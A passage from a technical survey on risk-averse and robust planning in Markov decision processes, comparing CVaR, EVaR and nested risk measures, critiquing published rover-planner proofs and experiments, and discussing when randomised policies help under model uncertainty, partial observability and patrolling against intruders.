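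For each $\zeta$ this is an expected cost in the augmented state, so by the usual argument a deterministic rule, with one action per augmented state, is optimal. If costs are discounted, Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz also add the current discount weight $\gamma^t$ to the state, because it determines how much the next cost adds to $y$.

In the same equation, once $y$ is positive, every further unit of cost adds exactly one unit of excess, so the rover minimises its plain expected cost. Baier and colleagues describe such policies as behaving recklessly after a series of unfortunate events. A designer who chose CVaR to make the rover careful may not want it to take the shortcut after a bad drive.

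The rule also conflicts with replanning. If the rover reached the site over soft ground and then minimised the CVaR of the remaining cost alone, it would compare 20 for the safe route with 40 for the shortcut and take the safe route, whereas the original plan takes the shortcut. Both choices are computed correctly, but the first minimises the CVaR of the remaining cost and the second that of the total cost. A robot that replans with CVaR at every step would therefore not carry out the policy that minimises the CVaR of the whole run.

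The table below lists what the best policy must depend on when there are no constraints and the probabilities are known. A deterministic policy that depends on the listed items is enough unless the second column shows that randomising can help.

| Objective | Can a coin help? | Discounted cost: what to track besides the state | Undiscounted total cost: what to track besides the state |
|---|---|---|---|
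| Expected cost | No | Nothing | Nothing |
| ERM | No | Time | Nothing, if the optimal value is finite |
| EVaR | No | Time | Nothing |
| CVaR | No | Accumulated cost and time | Accumulated cost |
| VaR | No | Accumulated cost and time | Accumulated cost |
| Mean plus semideviation | Yes | Accumulated cost and time | Accumulated cost |

The entries for undiscounted total cost assume a transient MDP. The last row follows from the formula for the semideviation, which has the same kink as CVaR's, but at the mean.

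For non-negative integer costs, Baier and colleagues report that the memory the best CVaR policy needs to track the accumulated cost can grow exponentially with the size of the problem description. One reason is that a cost written with $n$ binary digits can be as large as $2^n - 1$, and the rover may have to distinguish most of the totals up to that size. By contrast, they show that a planner can approximate the best ERM in time polynomial in the size of the MDP, the magnitude of the rewards and the number of digits of precision.

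Minimizing EVaR instead of CVaR requires no memory in a transient MDP, and it still limits the CVaR, because EVaR is never below the CVaR at the same level. In the drive example, always taking the safe route has the lowest EVaR at level 0.2, about 64.6. Its CVaR is 50, compared with 48 for the best rule with memory, so using a fixed action at the site raises the rover's CVaR by about 4%.

Marthe and colleagues use the policies on the optimality front as candidates for minimising CVaR, VaR or the chance of exceeding a given cost. In the drive example, there are two candidates, the shortcut, which minimises the ERM when $\theta$ is below about 0.045, and the safe route, which minimises it above that value. Their CVaRs are 58 and 50, so the safe route is selected again. No ERM policy can reproduce the rule that achieves a CVaR of 48, because that rule depends on the energy already used. Marthe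 and colleagues expect their approximation to be most useful when costs take many different values, which is also when the augmented state becomes too large to handle.

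## Risk applied step by step, and the rover planners built on it

Minimising the static CVaR of a whole trip gives a policy that depends on the energy already used, and a robot that replans along the way would not follow it. Applying the risk measure again at every step avoids both problems. If costs are discounted and there are no budgets, a deterministic stationary policy is then optimal under CVaR or EVaR. Ahmadi and colleagues built two rover planners on this idea, one for reaching a goal at the lowest total cost and one for staying within a fuel budget, though the guarantees for both are weaker than they first appear.

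### A Bellman equation in the original states

In the drive example, a rover that plans with nested CVaR at level 0.2 chooses its route back by scoring only the energy the return trip will use. The energy used on the way out would add the same constant to both routes' scores, so it doesn't affect the choice, and the rover takes the safe route after either kind of ground. This rule has a slightly higher static CVaR than the best rule with memory, but the rover would not change its plan when it reaches the site.

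Time consistency means that if two plans have the same costs until some later time, and one is no riskier than the other from then on, that plan is also no riskier now. Ruszczyński derived the nested form from time consistency and monotonicity, the condition that higher costs never get a lower risk score.

Nesting alone does not make memory unnecessary, because the risk measure at each step could itself depend on the history, for example by becoming stricter after a near miss. In *Risk-Averse Dynamic Programming for Markov Decision Processes* (2009), Ruszczyński therefore introduced Markov risk measures, which depend on the past only through the current state. Let $\sigma_{s,a}(V)$ be the risk measure applied to $V(s')$, where the next state $s'$ has distribution $P(\cdot \mid s,a)$. The Bellman equation is then

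$$V(s) = \min_{a \in A}\big\{ c(s,a) + \gamma\,\sigma_{s,a}(V) \big\}.$$

It differs from the ordinary equation only in having $\sigma_{s,a}(V)$ in place of the expected value of $V(s')$.

Çavuş and Ruszczyński (2014), in *Risk-Averse Control of Undiscounted Transient Markov Models*, prove that solving such an equation backwards gives an optimal policy for runs of fixed length. Two policies that differ only in their rule for the last step reach that step with the same distribution over states. If one rule's score is no higher than the other's in every state, the outer risk measures, being monotone, ensure that its policy's score at the start is no higher either. The planner can therefore choose the last action separately for each state, treat the resulting scores as final costs, and do the same one step earlier.

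For an infinite discounted run, the equation has exactly one bounded solution, for the same reason the ordinary Bellman equation does. If two guesses for $V$ differ by at most $\delta$, their risk scores also differ by at most $\delta$, because the risk measure is monotone and adding $\delta$ to a cost adds $\delta$ to its score. Discounting then shrinks the difference. Choosing a minimising action in each state again gives a deterministic stationary policy. Bäuerle and Glauner extend the result to continuous states and unbounded costs in *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* (2020).

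$\gamma$ can be moved outside the risk measure only if doubling a cost doubles its score. ERM doesn't meet this condition, so its best discounted policy changes over time. If the objective were instead defined by the equation above with ERM as the risk measure, the best policy would be stationary, but the policy's score would no longer be the ERM of the discounted total.

The risk level can also vary with the state. Cheng and Jaimungal allow this so that a planner can adjust its caution to the situation. A rover could use a CVaR level of 0.05 near a crater rim and 0.5 on flat ground, and its policy would still be stationary.

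### When a coin toss helps within a step

Whether randomising between actions can help under nested risk depends on how the planner scores a random choice. It can score each action separately and average the scores, or it can apply the risk measure to the combined distribution of outcomes, including the randomness in the choice of action. With averaging, randomising never scores better than the best single action. Cheng and Jaimungal describe averaging as arguably risk-neutral towards the agent's own randomness.

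If the risk measure covers the coin toss, the result depends on the measure. In the earlier example with the mean plus semideviation, routes A and B each scored 28.5, and a fair coin between them scored 28.0. A rover facing this choice at one step also does better with the coin under the nested measure. In 2012, the abstract of the first version of Çavuş and Ruszczyński's paper stated that a randomised policy can be strictly better than every deterministic one. Cheng, Jaimungal and Martin find the same for a broad class of nested measures and note that methods for learning risk-averse policies seldom consider randomised ones.

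Under CVaR, EVaR and ERM, choosing randomly between actions is never less risky than taking the least risky one, so the rover gains nothing by randomising within a step. When risk is applied step by step, a deterministic policy also needs no memory, unlike under static risk, because the rover faces the same comparison between actions every time it visits a cell.

### Reaching a goal: when the cost is infinite

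Without discounting, the nested total can be infinite even if the rover is certain to reach its goal. Ahmadi and colleagues overlooked this in *Risk-Averse Stochastic Shortest Path Planning*. They assume that costs are non-negative and bounded, and that from every state and under every policy, the rover has a positive chance of reaching the goal within some number of steps $\tau$. From this they derive three results:

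- every policy has a finite nested cost;
- the Bellman equation with $\gamma = 1$ has a unique solution, to which repeated substitution converges;
- a stationary policy is optimal exactly when it takes minimising actions in that equation.

A problem with one state besides the goal contradicts the first result. Each step costs 1 and leaves the rover where it is with probability 0.5. Under CVaR at level 0.15, the rover stays put in all of the worst 15% of outcomes, so the equation is $V = 1 + V$, which has no finite solution. Repeated substitution from zero gives 1, 2, 3 and so on. At level 0.6, staying put accounts for 0.5 of the worst 0.6, so

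$$V = 1 + \tfrac{0.5}{0.6}V, \qquad\text{which gives } V = 6.$$

| Score of the number of steps | Average | CVaR at level 0.6 | CVaR at level 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 2 | 2.67 | 4.67 |
| Nested | 2 | 6 | Infinite |
| Upper bound in the proof | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The bound in the last row is $\tau \bar c/(1-p)$, where $\bar c$ is the largest cost per step and $p$ is the largest probability of not having reached the goal after $\tau$ steps. Here $\tau = 1$, $\bar c = 1$ and $p = 0.5$, so the bound is 2, which equals the risk-neutral value.

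The proof goes wrong when it drops the weights that make the measure risk-averse. A coherent risk measure equals the largest average cost over a set of reweighted probabilities. For CVaR at level $\varepsilon$, the reweighting may multiply each probability by up to $1/\varepsilon$, as long as the probabilities still sum to 1. The true probability of still being on the way after $k$ steps is $0.5^k$. After reweighting at level 0.6, it is $(5/6)^k$, which sums to 6 over all $k$. At level 0.15, reweighting can make staying put certain, so the sum diverges. Ahmadi and colleagues bound each term by the true probability times the total weight, then treat that weight as at most 1.

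If a step has zero cost, the equation at level 0.15 becomes $V = V$. Every number solves it, so the claim of a unique solution also fails, although the correct value is zero.

Su and colleagues raise the same objection. They list nested CVaR among the total-reward criteria that have stationary optimal policies, but warn that its value can be unbounded even in a transient MDP.

Çavuş and Ruszczyński had already used the one-state example to show that a transient process is not enough. They require the model to be risk-transient, meaning that the expected number of visits to non-goal states stays bounded even if the worst allowed reweighting changes from step to step. If the same bound holds for all Markov policies and some continuity conditions are met, a suitably bounded function solves the Bellman equation if and only if it gives the lowest cost among deterministic stationary policies. A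 policy that takes a minimising action in each state attains that cost. Unlike Ahmadi and colleagues, they also allow negative costs, so the theorem covers a rover that collects rewards.

For CVaR at level $\varepsilon$ on a finite map where every move has a positive cost, a designer can check directly whether a policy's nested cost is finite. The cost is infinite if the rover can reach a group of non-goal cells where, from every cell, the chance of staying in the group for another step is at least $\varepsilon$, and finite otherwise. Suppose each forward move costs 1 unit and fails with probability 0.2, leaving the rover in place. At level 0.15 the nested cost is infinite, however near the goal is. At level 0.3 each cell adds 3 units to the nested cost, compared with an average cost of 1.25 units.

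The condition also depends on the risk measure. With the mean plus semideviation, the one-state problem has a score of 4, and a smaller weight on the semideviation brings the score closer to 2.

A problem can also have a finite optimum when some policies have infinite cost. On the sandy slope, always climbing has an infinite nested CVaR at level 0.2, because each attempt fails half the time. The detour costs 25, so the equation is $V = \min\{10 + V,\, 25\}$, whose solution is 25. The Bellman equation of Ahmadi and colleagues can still give the right policy in such cases, but their assumption does not guarantee that it will.

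Discounting makes the value finite but does not remove the pessimism. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the one-state problem has a value of 20 at level 0.15, which is the cost of never leaving, while the risk-neutral value is about 1.9. A designer who sees only a finite number may not notice that it was computed as if escape were impossible.

### Adding budgets: a lower bound and a greedy policy

In *Constrained Risk-Averse Markov Decision Processes*, Ahmadi and colleagues apply nested discounted risk to both the objective and the budgets. With one budget, the problem is to minimise $\rho_\pi(c)$ subject to $\rho_\pi(d) \le \beta$, where $\rho_\pi$ is the nested risk under policy $\pi$. They attach a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ to the budget and solve

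$$\begin{aligned}
\max_{V,\;\lambda \ge 0}\quad & \sum_s \mu(s)V(s) - \lambda\beta\\
\text{subject to}\quad & V(s) \le c(s,a) + \lambda d(s,a) + \gamma\,\sigma_{s,a}(V) \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and } a.
\end{aligned}$$

For a fixed $\lambda$, this is the Bellman equation for the combined cost $c + \lambda d$, written as an optimisation problem. In each state, the planner then takes the action that minimises the right-hand side. This greedy policy is deterministic and stationary by construction.

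The main theorem shows that the program's value is a lower bound on the cost of the best policy within the budget. It does not show that the greedy policy meets the budget, or that its cost is close to the bound. Ahmadi, Rosolia and colleagues (2021), in *Risk-Averse Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, give the full proof, which contains two inequalities:

$$\begin{aligned}
\min_\pi \max_{\lambda \ge 0} \big\{\rho_\pi(c) + \lambda\rho_\pi(d) - \lambda\beta\big\}
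&\ge \min_\pi \max_{\lambda \ge 0} \big\{\rho_\pi(c+\lambda d) - \lambda\beta\big\}\\
&\ge \max_{\lambda \ge 0} \min_\pi \big\{\rho_\pi(c+\lambda d) - \lambda\beta\big\}.
\end{aligned}$$

The top left expression equals the constrained optimum. If a policy exceeds the budget, raising $\lambda$ without limit makes the expression infinite. If the policy stays within the budget, the best choice is $\lambda = 0$.

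The first inequality holds because, under a coherent risk measure, the risk of a sum of costs is never greater than the sum of their individual risks. Suppose one step has a 0.1 chance of a collision that costs 10, a 0.1 chance of a slip that uses 10 extra units of fuel, and no chance of both. At level 0.15, each cost has a CVaR of about 6.7, so with $\lambda = 1$ the two CVaRs add up to 13.3. The combined cost is 10 with probability 0.2, so its CVaR is 10. The program therefore underestimates the risk of facing two different dangers.

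The second inequality comes from choosing the multiplier before the policy. For expected costs, both inequalities become equalities if policies may randomise, and the program becomes the usual linear program for a CMDP. Even then the greedy policy can fail. In the three-speed example, the correct multipliers leave slow and fast tied, and each breaks a limit. If the limits in that example apply to CVaR at level 0.15, and the risk measure also covers the coin toss used to mix speeds, mixing slow and fast is no longer allowed. The best policy is then the deterministic stationary one that always goes medium, at a cost of 7. The method does not find this policy, because the greedy rule still selects slow or fast, and the program's lower bound is still 2.6.

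A designer can check the greedy policy by calculating its own nested cost and fuel use, which requires only repeated substitution with the actions held fixed. If the fuel use is within the budget, the policy's cost exceeds the optimum by at most the difference between that cost and a valid lower bound. Ahmadi and colleagues describe their policies as suboptimal but report neither their nested cost nor their fuel use.

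The program is also harder to solve than a linear program. Coherent risk measures are convex in $V$, so each constraint requires $V(s)$ to lie below a convex function, and the set of such points is generally not convex. Ahmadi and colleagues treat the problem as a difference-convex program, in which every function is a difference of two convex ones. Their software replaces the convex function that bounds $V(s)$ with its tangent at the current guess, solves the resulting convex problem, and repeats. This procedure can stop at a local solution. A tangent to a convex function never lies above it, so a point that satisfies the tangent constraints also satisfies the original ones and still gives a valid lower bound.

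However, their CVaR version loses this guarantee. CVaR is a minimum over a threshold $\zeta$, so $V(s)$ must satisfy the constraint for every value of $\zeta$. Ahmadi and colleagues make $\zeta$ a variable of the program, shared by all cells, so the solver needs to satisfy the constraint for only one value, which it can select. With $\lambda = 0$ and $V(s) = \gamma\zeta$ in every cell, all the constraints hold for any $\zeta \ge 0$, so the objective can grow without limit. Their EVaR version has the same flaw when its parameter approaches zero. The finite values in the paper must therefore come from local solutions, and they need not be lower bounds.

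For a fixed multiplier, repeated substitution into the Bellman equation avoids the difficulty. To compute a CVaR, the planner sorts only the few cells that a move can reach. At a discount factor of 0.95, about 180 rounds of substitution reduce the error by a factor of 10,000. With one budget, the planner would search over a single number, $\lambda$. Ahmadi and colleagues considered this kind of method for the shortest path problem but set it aside because the equations are nonlinear and not smooth.

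### The grid experiments

Ahmadi and colleagues tested both planners on simulated maps with obstacles in a quarter of the cells. To represent errors in the map, they moved some single-cell obstacles to a neighbouring cell with probability 0.2. They ran each policy 100 times. The table shows the percentage of runs with a collision.

| Planner and map | States | Expectation | CVaR | EVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
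| Fuel budget, 10 × 10 | 100 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Fuel budget, 15 × 15 | 225 | 18 | 3 | 0 |
| Fuel budget, 20 × 20 | 400 | 21 | 5 | 2 |
| Shortest path, 4 × 5 | 20 | 39 | 10 | 7 |
| Shortest path, 10 × 10 | 100 | 46 | 13 | 10 |
| Shortest path, 10 × 20 | 200 | 58 | 15 | 12 |

The planner with a fuel budget used a risk level of 0.15 for CVaR and EVaR. The shortest path results shown are for level 0.3. At the milder level of 0.7, the shortest path planner collided in 14% to 21% of runs with CVaR and 9% to 17% with EVaR.

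Both risk measures clearly reduced collisions compared with expected cost, because they give bad outcomes more weight. At level 0.15, CVaR can multiply the probability of a bad outcome by almost seven, so at every step the planner treats a 5% chance of slipping into an obstacle as a 33% chance. The rover therefore keeps its distance from obstacles, which also helps when an obstacle is not quite where the map shows it.

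The evidence that EVaR is better than CVaR is weaker. With the fuel budget, the CVaR planner had 9 collisions in 300 runs and the EVaR planner had 2. If the two had the same collision rate, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in 15. EVaR is also more cautious than CVaR at the same level, so a CVaR planner with a lower level might do just as well. The results show little about the drawbacks of more caution, because Ahmadi and colleagues report neither trip length nor fuel use.

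The stated fuel budgets were 50, 10 and 200 for the three maps, from smallest to largest. Each move uses 2 units of fuel, and the discount factor is 0.95, so the discounted fuel use over an endless run is

$$2 + 2\cdot 0.95 + 2 \cdot 0.95^2 + \cdots = \frac{2}{1-0.95} = 40.$$

No policy's constraint cost can exceed 40, and neither can its nested risk, so the budgets of 50 and 200 have no effect on those two maps. Ahmadi and colleagues do not give this calculation, but it follows from their stated numbers. Without an active constraint, the nested-risk problem has a deterministic stationary optimum and needs no Lagrange multiplier. The stated objective then penalizes only collisions, so reaching the goal helps the rover only because collisions stop there.

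The budget of 10 on the middle map is instead very tight. Five moves use 9.05 discounted units and six use 10.6, so the rover would have to reach the goal in about five moves. In that many moves, it can reach at most 36 of the 225 cells from its starting corner. If the goal is farther away, no policy meets the budget, and the linear program for expected cost would have no finite maximum, but the paper reports a value of 7.53. The 10 may be a misprint for 100, but a budget of 100 would also have no effect on the rover's choices.

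The experiments show that nested risk measures can make a simulated rover more cautious around obstacles, but they barely test planning under a fuel budget. Every policy compared was deterministic and stationary, so the differences in collisions come from the objective and its risk level. Ahmadi and colleagues did not compare these policies with a randomised policy or with one that tracks the fuel already used. They also did not run any of the policies on a robot, so the experiments do not test their remark that deterministic stationary policies are more convenient on real machines.

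## Uncertain models, hidden states and opponents

The planning methods described so far assume known transition probabilities, an observable robot state and no opponent who can react to the policy. If any of these assumptions fails, randomising can be better than any fixed rule, even if the objective is a plain expected cost and there is no budget.

### Transition probabilities known only within a set

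Suppose a rover can return to its base by either of two tracks, one firm and one soft. Driving on the firm track uses 10 units of energy and driving on the soft one uses 30, but the map does not show which is which. If the rover always takes the same track, it may use 30 units. If it tosses a fair coin to choose, its expected use is 20 units whichever track is soft.

A robust MDP describes such a problem by replacing the known transition probabilities with an uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$ of possible ones. The designer then minimises the worst expected cost over the set:

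$$\min_{\pi}\, \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}}\, J_c(\pi, P).$$

The coin helps because exactly one of the two tracks is soft and the rover doesn't know which. If both could be soft at once, no policy could guarantee less than 30 units, and always going left would do as well as flipping the coin.

An uncertainty set is sa-rectangular if an imagined adversary can choose the worst transition probabilities separately for each state and action. It is s-rectangular if the adversary chooses separately for each state, but the choices for different actions in that state may depend on each other. Let $q_a(P)$ be the expected cost of taking action $a$ now and continuing with given costs afterwards, and let $\pi(a)$ be the probability of taking $a$. With an sa-rectangular set,

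$$\max_P \sum_a \pi(a)\,q_a(P) = \sum_a \pi(a) \max_P q_a(P) \ge \min_a \max_P q_a(P),$$

so randomising is never better than the best single action. When the actions are tied together, a single $P$ may not be the worst for all of them, and the left-hand side can be smaller than the sum of the separate worst cases. In the example, these are 20 and 30.

Nested CVaR planners belong to the sa-rectangular case if they score each action separately, because CVaR then reweights each action's outcomes independently of the other actions. In *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets*, Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026) credit two papers from 2005 with the general result that some deterministic stationary policy is optimal for sa-rectangular sets. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem showed in 2013 that some stationary policy is still optimal for s-rectangular sets,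 but it may have to randomise. Designers may accept randomisation because s-rectangular sets are less pessimistic. Ho and colleagues note that these sets typically lead to better policies, for example when the set is estimated from data.

Grand-Clément shows that the policy has to mix at most d + 1 actions in a state, where d is the dimension of the uncertainty there, roughly the number of unknown quantities that can vary independently. If a single unknown slip rate affects all eight moves in a cell linearly, the rover needs to mix at most two of them. Unlike the bound for budgets, this one applies to each state separately, so the policy may have to randomise in every cell.

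The result for stationary policies also requires the uncertainty set to be convex, meaning it contains every weighted average of its models. If the rover makes many trips and the same track is always the soft one, the set contains only two models and is not convex. The rover can toss a coin to choose its first track, see how much energy it uses, and take the firm track from then on. This uses 20 units on average on the first trip and 10 on each later one. A deterministic policy with memory uses at most 30 units on the first trip and 10 on each later one, so the coin helps only on the first trip.

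If instead the left track is firm with an unknown probability $p$ on each trip, and the right track is firm otherwise, the set is convex. At $p = 0.5$ both tracks average 20 units whatever happened on earlier trips, so no policy can guarantee a lower average. The rover can achieve this average without the coin by alternating tracks. The left track averages $30 - 20p$ units and the right one $10 + 20p$, so the expected total for one trip on each is 40 units for every $p$.

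Uncertainty can also be linked across states. In *Robust Deterministic Policies for Markov Decision Processes under Budgeted Uncertainty*, Wu, Demeulemeester and Matuschke (2024) study problems in which only a limited number of things can go wrong. Suppose a rover reaches one of three junctions, with probabilities 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, and then drives to one of two shelters, at most one of which is closed. Choosing the shelter by coin toss gives the rover at least a 50% chance of finding it open. The best fixed rule sends the rover to one shelter from the first junction and to the other shelter from the remaining two, which guarantees only a 40% chance.

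With more junctions and shelters, finding the best fixed rule means dividing the junctions into groups with nearly equal total probabilities. Wu and colleagues prove that this is NP-hard even if only one shelter can close. But a planner can efficiently find the best randomised policy when the uncertainty affects only the rewards.

Under a risk measure such as CVaR, randomising has no benefit when the probabilities are known, but it can help when they are uncertain. Delage and colleagues show that for every ambiguity-averse risk measure with a mild continuity condition, some decision problem has a random choice strictly better than every deterministic one. This does not mean that such problems are common.

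The benefit also depends on calculating the worst case before the coin is tossed. Once the rover has selected the left track, it may again use 30 units, so the coin doesn't help a designer who wants a guarantee for the route actually taken.

The rover in the track example would not need the coin if it could test the ground before choosing, or if the designer assigned a probability to each model, which would turn the problem back into an ordinary MDP. It would also not need the coin if there were a third track that always used 18 units, because that track would be better than any mix of the first two. In a later version of their paper, Wu and colleagues cite work that describes such cases as saddle points of a game. A fixed policy is optimal if it is the best response to some model in the set and that model is the worst one for the policy.

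### A budget under every possible model

When the transition probabilities are known, a stationary policy that chooses actions at random at every visit to a state can match the expected costs of a policy drawn at random before the run. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a two-state example where this fails because the transition probabilities are uncertain.

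In a rover example, the robot moves between a dig site, where it earns 1 unit of reward per step, and a sunny spot. At the dig site it can stay or try to leave, and an attempt to leave succeeds with an unknown probability between 0.25 and 0.75. From the sunny spot it always returns to the dig site. The discount factor is 0.5, and the rover must guarantee at least 0.1 discounted steps in the sun. Each guarantee uses its own worst case, so the one for digging assumes that attempts to leave succeed with probability 0.75, and the one for sunlight assumes 0.25.

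| Policy | Guaranteed digging | Guaranteed sunlight |
|---|---|---|
| Always stay | 2 | 0 |
| Always try to leave | 1.455 | 0.222 |
| Try to leave with probability 0.421 at every visit | 1.727 | 0.1 |
| Before the run, draw "always try to leave" with probability 0.45 and "always stay" otherwise | 1.755 | 0.1 |

The best deterministic stationary policy that meets the requirement always tries to leave, and it gives 1.455. The best stationary policy that randomizes at each visit gives 1.727. Drawing a policy at random in advance gives 1.755, which equals the value of the dual problem, where a multiplier weights sunlight. Randomizing at each visit would need a probability of 0.373 to match the draw's digging and 0.421 to match its sunlight, so no single probability matches both. The two differ because the conversion between the methods depends on the success rate.

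These values come from the formulas of Ma and colleagues with a requirement of 0.1. Their numerical example uses a requirement of 1, which no policy can guarantee, but the table shows that the gap also exists at achievable levels. Ma and colleagues conclude that methods based on Lagrange multipliers may fail to find the best policy that meets the constraints. Their alternative improves a constraint whenever the current policy violates it and otherwise improves the objective.

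Measuring the success rate exactly would remove the gap, but the rover might still have to randomise because of the budget. A fixed action would be enough if the requirement were zero or exactly 0.222, the value guaranteed by always trying to leave.

### Places that look alike

Robots often cannot observe their state directly. Two stretches of corridor may produce the same camera image but require different actions, a problem known as perceptual aliasing. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) describes this by adding a set of observations and the probability of each observation in each state. A memoryless policy uses only the latest observation.

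Suppose a charging dock lies between two cells that look identical, with a wall at each end. The robot is equally likely to start in either cell. It must go east from the left cell and west from the right cell to reach the dock. If it goes the wrong way, it hits the wall and stays where it is.

| Rule | Chance of reaching the dock | Average number of moves |
|---|---|---|
| Always go east | 0.5 | Infinite |
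| Go east with probability 0.9 | 1 | 5.6 |
| Toss a fair coin | 1 | 2 |
| Go east, then west if that fails | 1 | 1.5 |

The usual argument for a fixed action relies on choosing the best action for each state separately, so it fails here, where one choice has to work for two states. A robot that chooses each move by flipping a coin will eventually go the right way, but one that remembers its last move needs at most two moves and no coin.

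The post *In partially observable environments, stochastic policies can be optimal* gives an example in which memory has a larger advantage. An agent moves between two states that it cannot tell apart. In each state, one action earns a reward of $R$ and moves the agent to the other state, while the other action loses $R$ and leaves it in place. The action that earns $R$ in one state loses $R$ in the other. Always taking the same action loses $R$ on every turn except perhaps the first, and choosing by a fair coin flip averages zero. Alternating between the actions earns $R$ on every turn after the first, and possibly on the first as well.

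A more general solution is to keep a belief state, which is a probability for each possible state given everything observed so far. In the dock example, the belief starts at 0.5 for each cell. After a failed move east, the right cell has probability 1. The belief contains all the information the robot needs from its history, so the problem becomes an MDP whose states are beliefs. *Perseus* (2011), which presents a planner for such problems, explains that an optimal policy then specifies one action for each belief.

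The drawback is that there are infinitely many possible beliefs. According to the survey *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2023), computing an optimal policy for a POMDP is undecidable in general, so no algorithm can solve every case. Finding the best memoryless randomised policy is NP-hard.

*The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (2021) proves that a memoryless policy needs to randomise only for observations that more than one state can produce. For those observations, *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (2015) bounds the amount of randomness needed by the number of states that look alike, whatever the rewards are. In the dock example, the robot would not need to flip a coin if one of the cells had a painted mark.

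Winterer, Wimmer and colleagues tested how much a little randomness or memory adds to a deterministic memoryless policy in *Strengthening Deterministic Policies for POMDPs*. Their planner solves a mixed-integer linear program in which binary variables indicate which action the policy takes after each observation. They add randomness through extra actions that choose among the available moves with fixed probabilities. The "light" version adds one action that chooses uniformly among all the moves, and the "heavy" version adds a uniform choice for every subset of them.

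One planner adds memory by splitting observations. If the robot's previous observation and action show which of two similar states it is in, the planner gives those states different labels. A heuristic adds this memory only where a different action would improve the current policy.

| Benchmark | No coin or memory | Light coin | Heavy coin | Memory only | Best with both | Reference planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
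| 4 × 4 grid, reward | 0.22 | 0.41 | 3.0 | 0.22 | 3.55 | 3.55 |
| 4 × 4 grid with a trap, chance of reaching the goal | 0.21 | 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Cheese maze, reward | 0.62 | 1.2 | 1.84 | 3.34 | 2.1 | 3.40 |
| Space shuttle, reward | 18 | 18 | 18 | 31.25 | 31.25 | 31.25 |

In the grid with a trap, all 14 starting cells look the same to the agent. The fixed policy always moves right, which reaches the goal from only three of them. The light-coin policy moves randomly in all four directions and often ends in the trap. The heavy-coin policy chooses randomly between right and down, towards the goal in the lower right corner, and reaches it 85% of the time.

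The shuttle delivers cargo between two stations that it can see only when it faces them. It has to remember which station comes next, and randomizing its actions does not help. Memory alone gave no improvement on the two small grids because the heuristic stops as soon as one round of splitting brings no gain. On the reward grid, the belief-based reference planner reached 3.55 in 0.05 seconds, while Winterer and colleagues' best combination of randomization and memory took 34 seconds. Their method, however, can handle several requirements at once and produces policies that are easy to inspect.

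Other evidence also suggests that randomising matters less once a robot has some memory. *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (2025) cites a proof that deterministic policies using a finite history can come arbitrarily close to the best deterministic POMDP policy. It also cites experiments that cast doubt on the general claim that randomised memoryless policies do better than deterministic ones.

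### Intruders who watch the patrol

An intruder can react to a robot's policy, unlike the ground under a rover. Suppose a robot guards two sites, and in each time step it can either stay where it is or move to the other site. An intruder sees where the robot is, knows its policy and picks a site to attack. The robot catches the intruder if it visits that site before the attack ends.

| Patrol | Chance of capture, attack lasts 1 step | Chance of capture, attack lasts 2 steps |
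|---|---|---|
| Alternate between the sites | 0 | 1 |
| Toss a fair coin at every step | 1/2 | 3/4 |

If the attack takes one step, the intruder can strike the site where the alternating robot is now, because that robot is certain to leave. If the robot instead picks its next site by coin flip, both sites are equally risky for the intruder. If the attack takes two steps, the alternating robot always returns in time, while the coin-flipping robot misses the site twice in a row with probability 1/4.

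More generally, let $T_{ij}$ be the time until a robot now at site $i$ next visits site $j$, and let $\tau_j$ be the duration of an attack there. The capture probability of a patrol is

$$\min_{i,j}\; \mathbb{P}(T_{ij} \le \tau_j),$$

which assumes that the intruder chooses the best site and moment. Against an intruder who knows the timetable, a fixed repeating route has a capture probability of 1 if no site goes unvisited for longer than an attack takes, and 0 otherwise.

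A patrol that moves at random can still be predictable. *Random Walks with Traversal Costs* (2026) points out that an intruder cares about the time until the next visit, while some earlier methods maximise the randomness of each move. The paper therefore treats variation in the time between visits as useful, although planners usually treat variance as a risk.

Memory can improve a random patrol. In *Deceptive Stochastic Patrolling via Markov Chain Lifting*, John, Díaz-García and colleagues (2026) give each site several internal states, so that the robot's next move can depend on more than its location. In their example, a corridor of four sites, a deterministic memoryless robot cannot patrol every site because it always leaves a middle site in the same direction. A memoryless robot that flips a fair coin at the middle sites takes 25/6, or about 4.2, steps on average to reach an intruder,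 who is placed at each site with probability proportional to how often the robot visits it. A robot that remembers its direction can sweep back and forth, which reduces the average to 47/18, or about 2.6, steps.

The sweep is deterministic and is the faster patrol against an intruder who does not time the attack. But an intruder who watches the robot leave one end of the corridor knows it will not return for six steps. The best patrol therefore depends on what the intruder can observe.

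John and colleagues also optimised patrols for two real maps. On an 18-site map of a building at the University of Coimbra, with attacks lasting 159 seconds, adding memory to a random patrol raised the capture probability from 6% to 26%. In a separate optimisation for speed, the average time to reach a site fell from 315 to 72 seconds. On a map of 12 police patrol locations in San Francisco, where the robot can travel directly between any two sites, the capture probability rose only from 17.3% to 18.1%. Memory helps most when there are few connections between sites, because a robot without it can waste a lot of time going back the way it came.

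These capture probabilities assume that the intruder sees the robot's location but not its internal state. An intruder who fits a memoryless model to the robot's movements would expect a 6% risk of capture in Coimbra but face 26%. However, past movements can reveal the internal state. In the corridor sweep, one previous position is enough to show the robot's direction. John and colleagues leave intruders who exploit this to later work. They also do not compare their patrols with a fixed route.

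Randomised patrols also have practical limits. *Time-Constrained Intelligent Adversaries for Automation Vulnerability Testing* (2025) agrees that a fully deterministic patrol is at a disadvantage against an intelligent attacker. It also notes that almost all game-theoretic methods for designing random patrols handle only one robot, and that any change to the environment invalidates the precomputed probabilities.

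A patrol robot does not need to choose its moves at random if attacks take longer than the longest gap between visits. A designer can sometimes arrange this with a faster robot, more robots or stronger locks. The robot could also follow a long list of moves drawn at random in advance. This patrol is deterministic once the list exists, but it depends on the time step and works only as long as the intruder cannot obtain the list.

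## Computing the best deterministic policy under constraints

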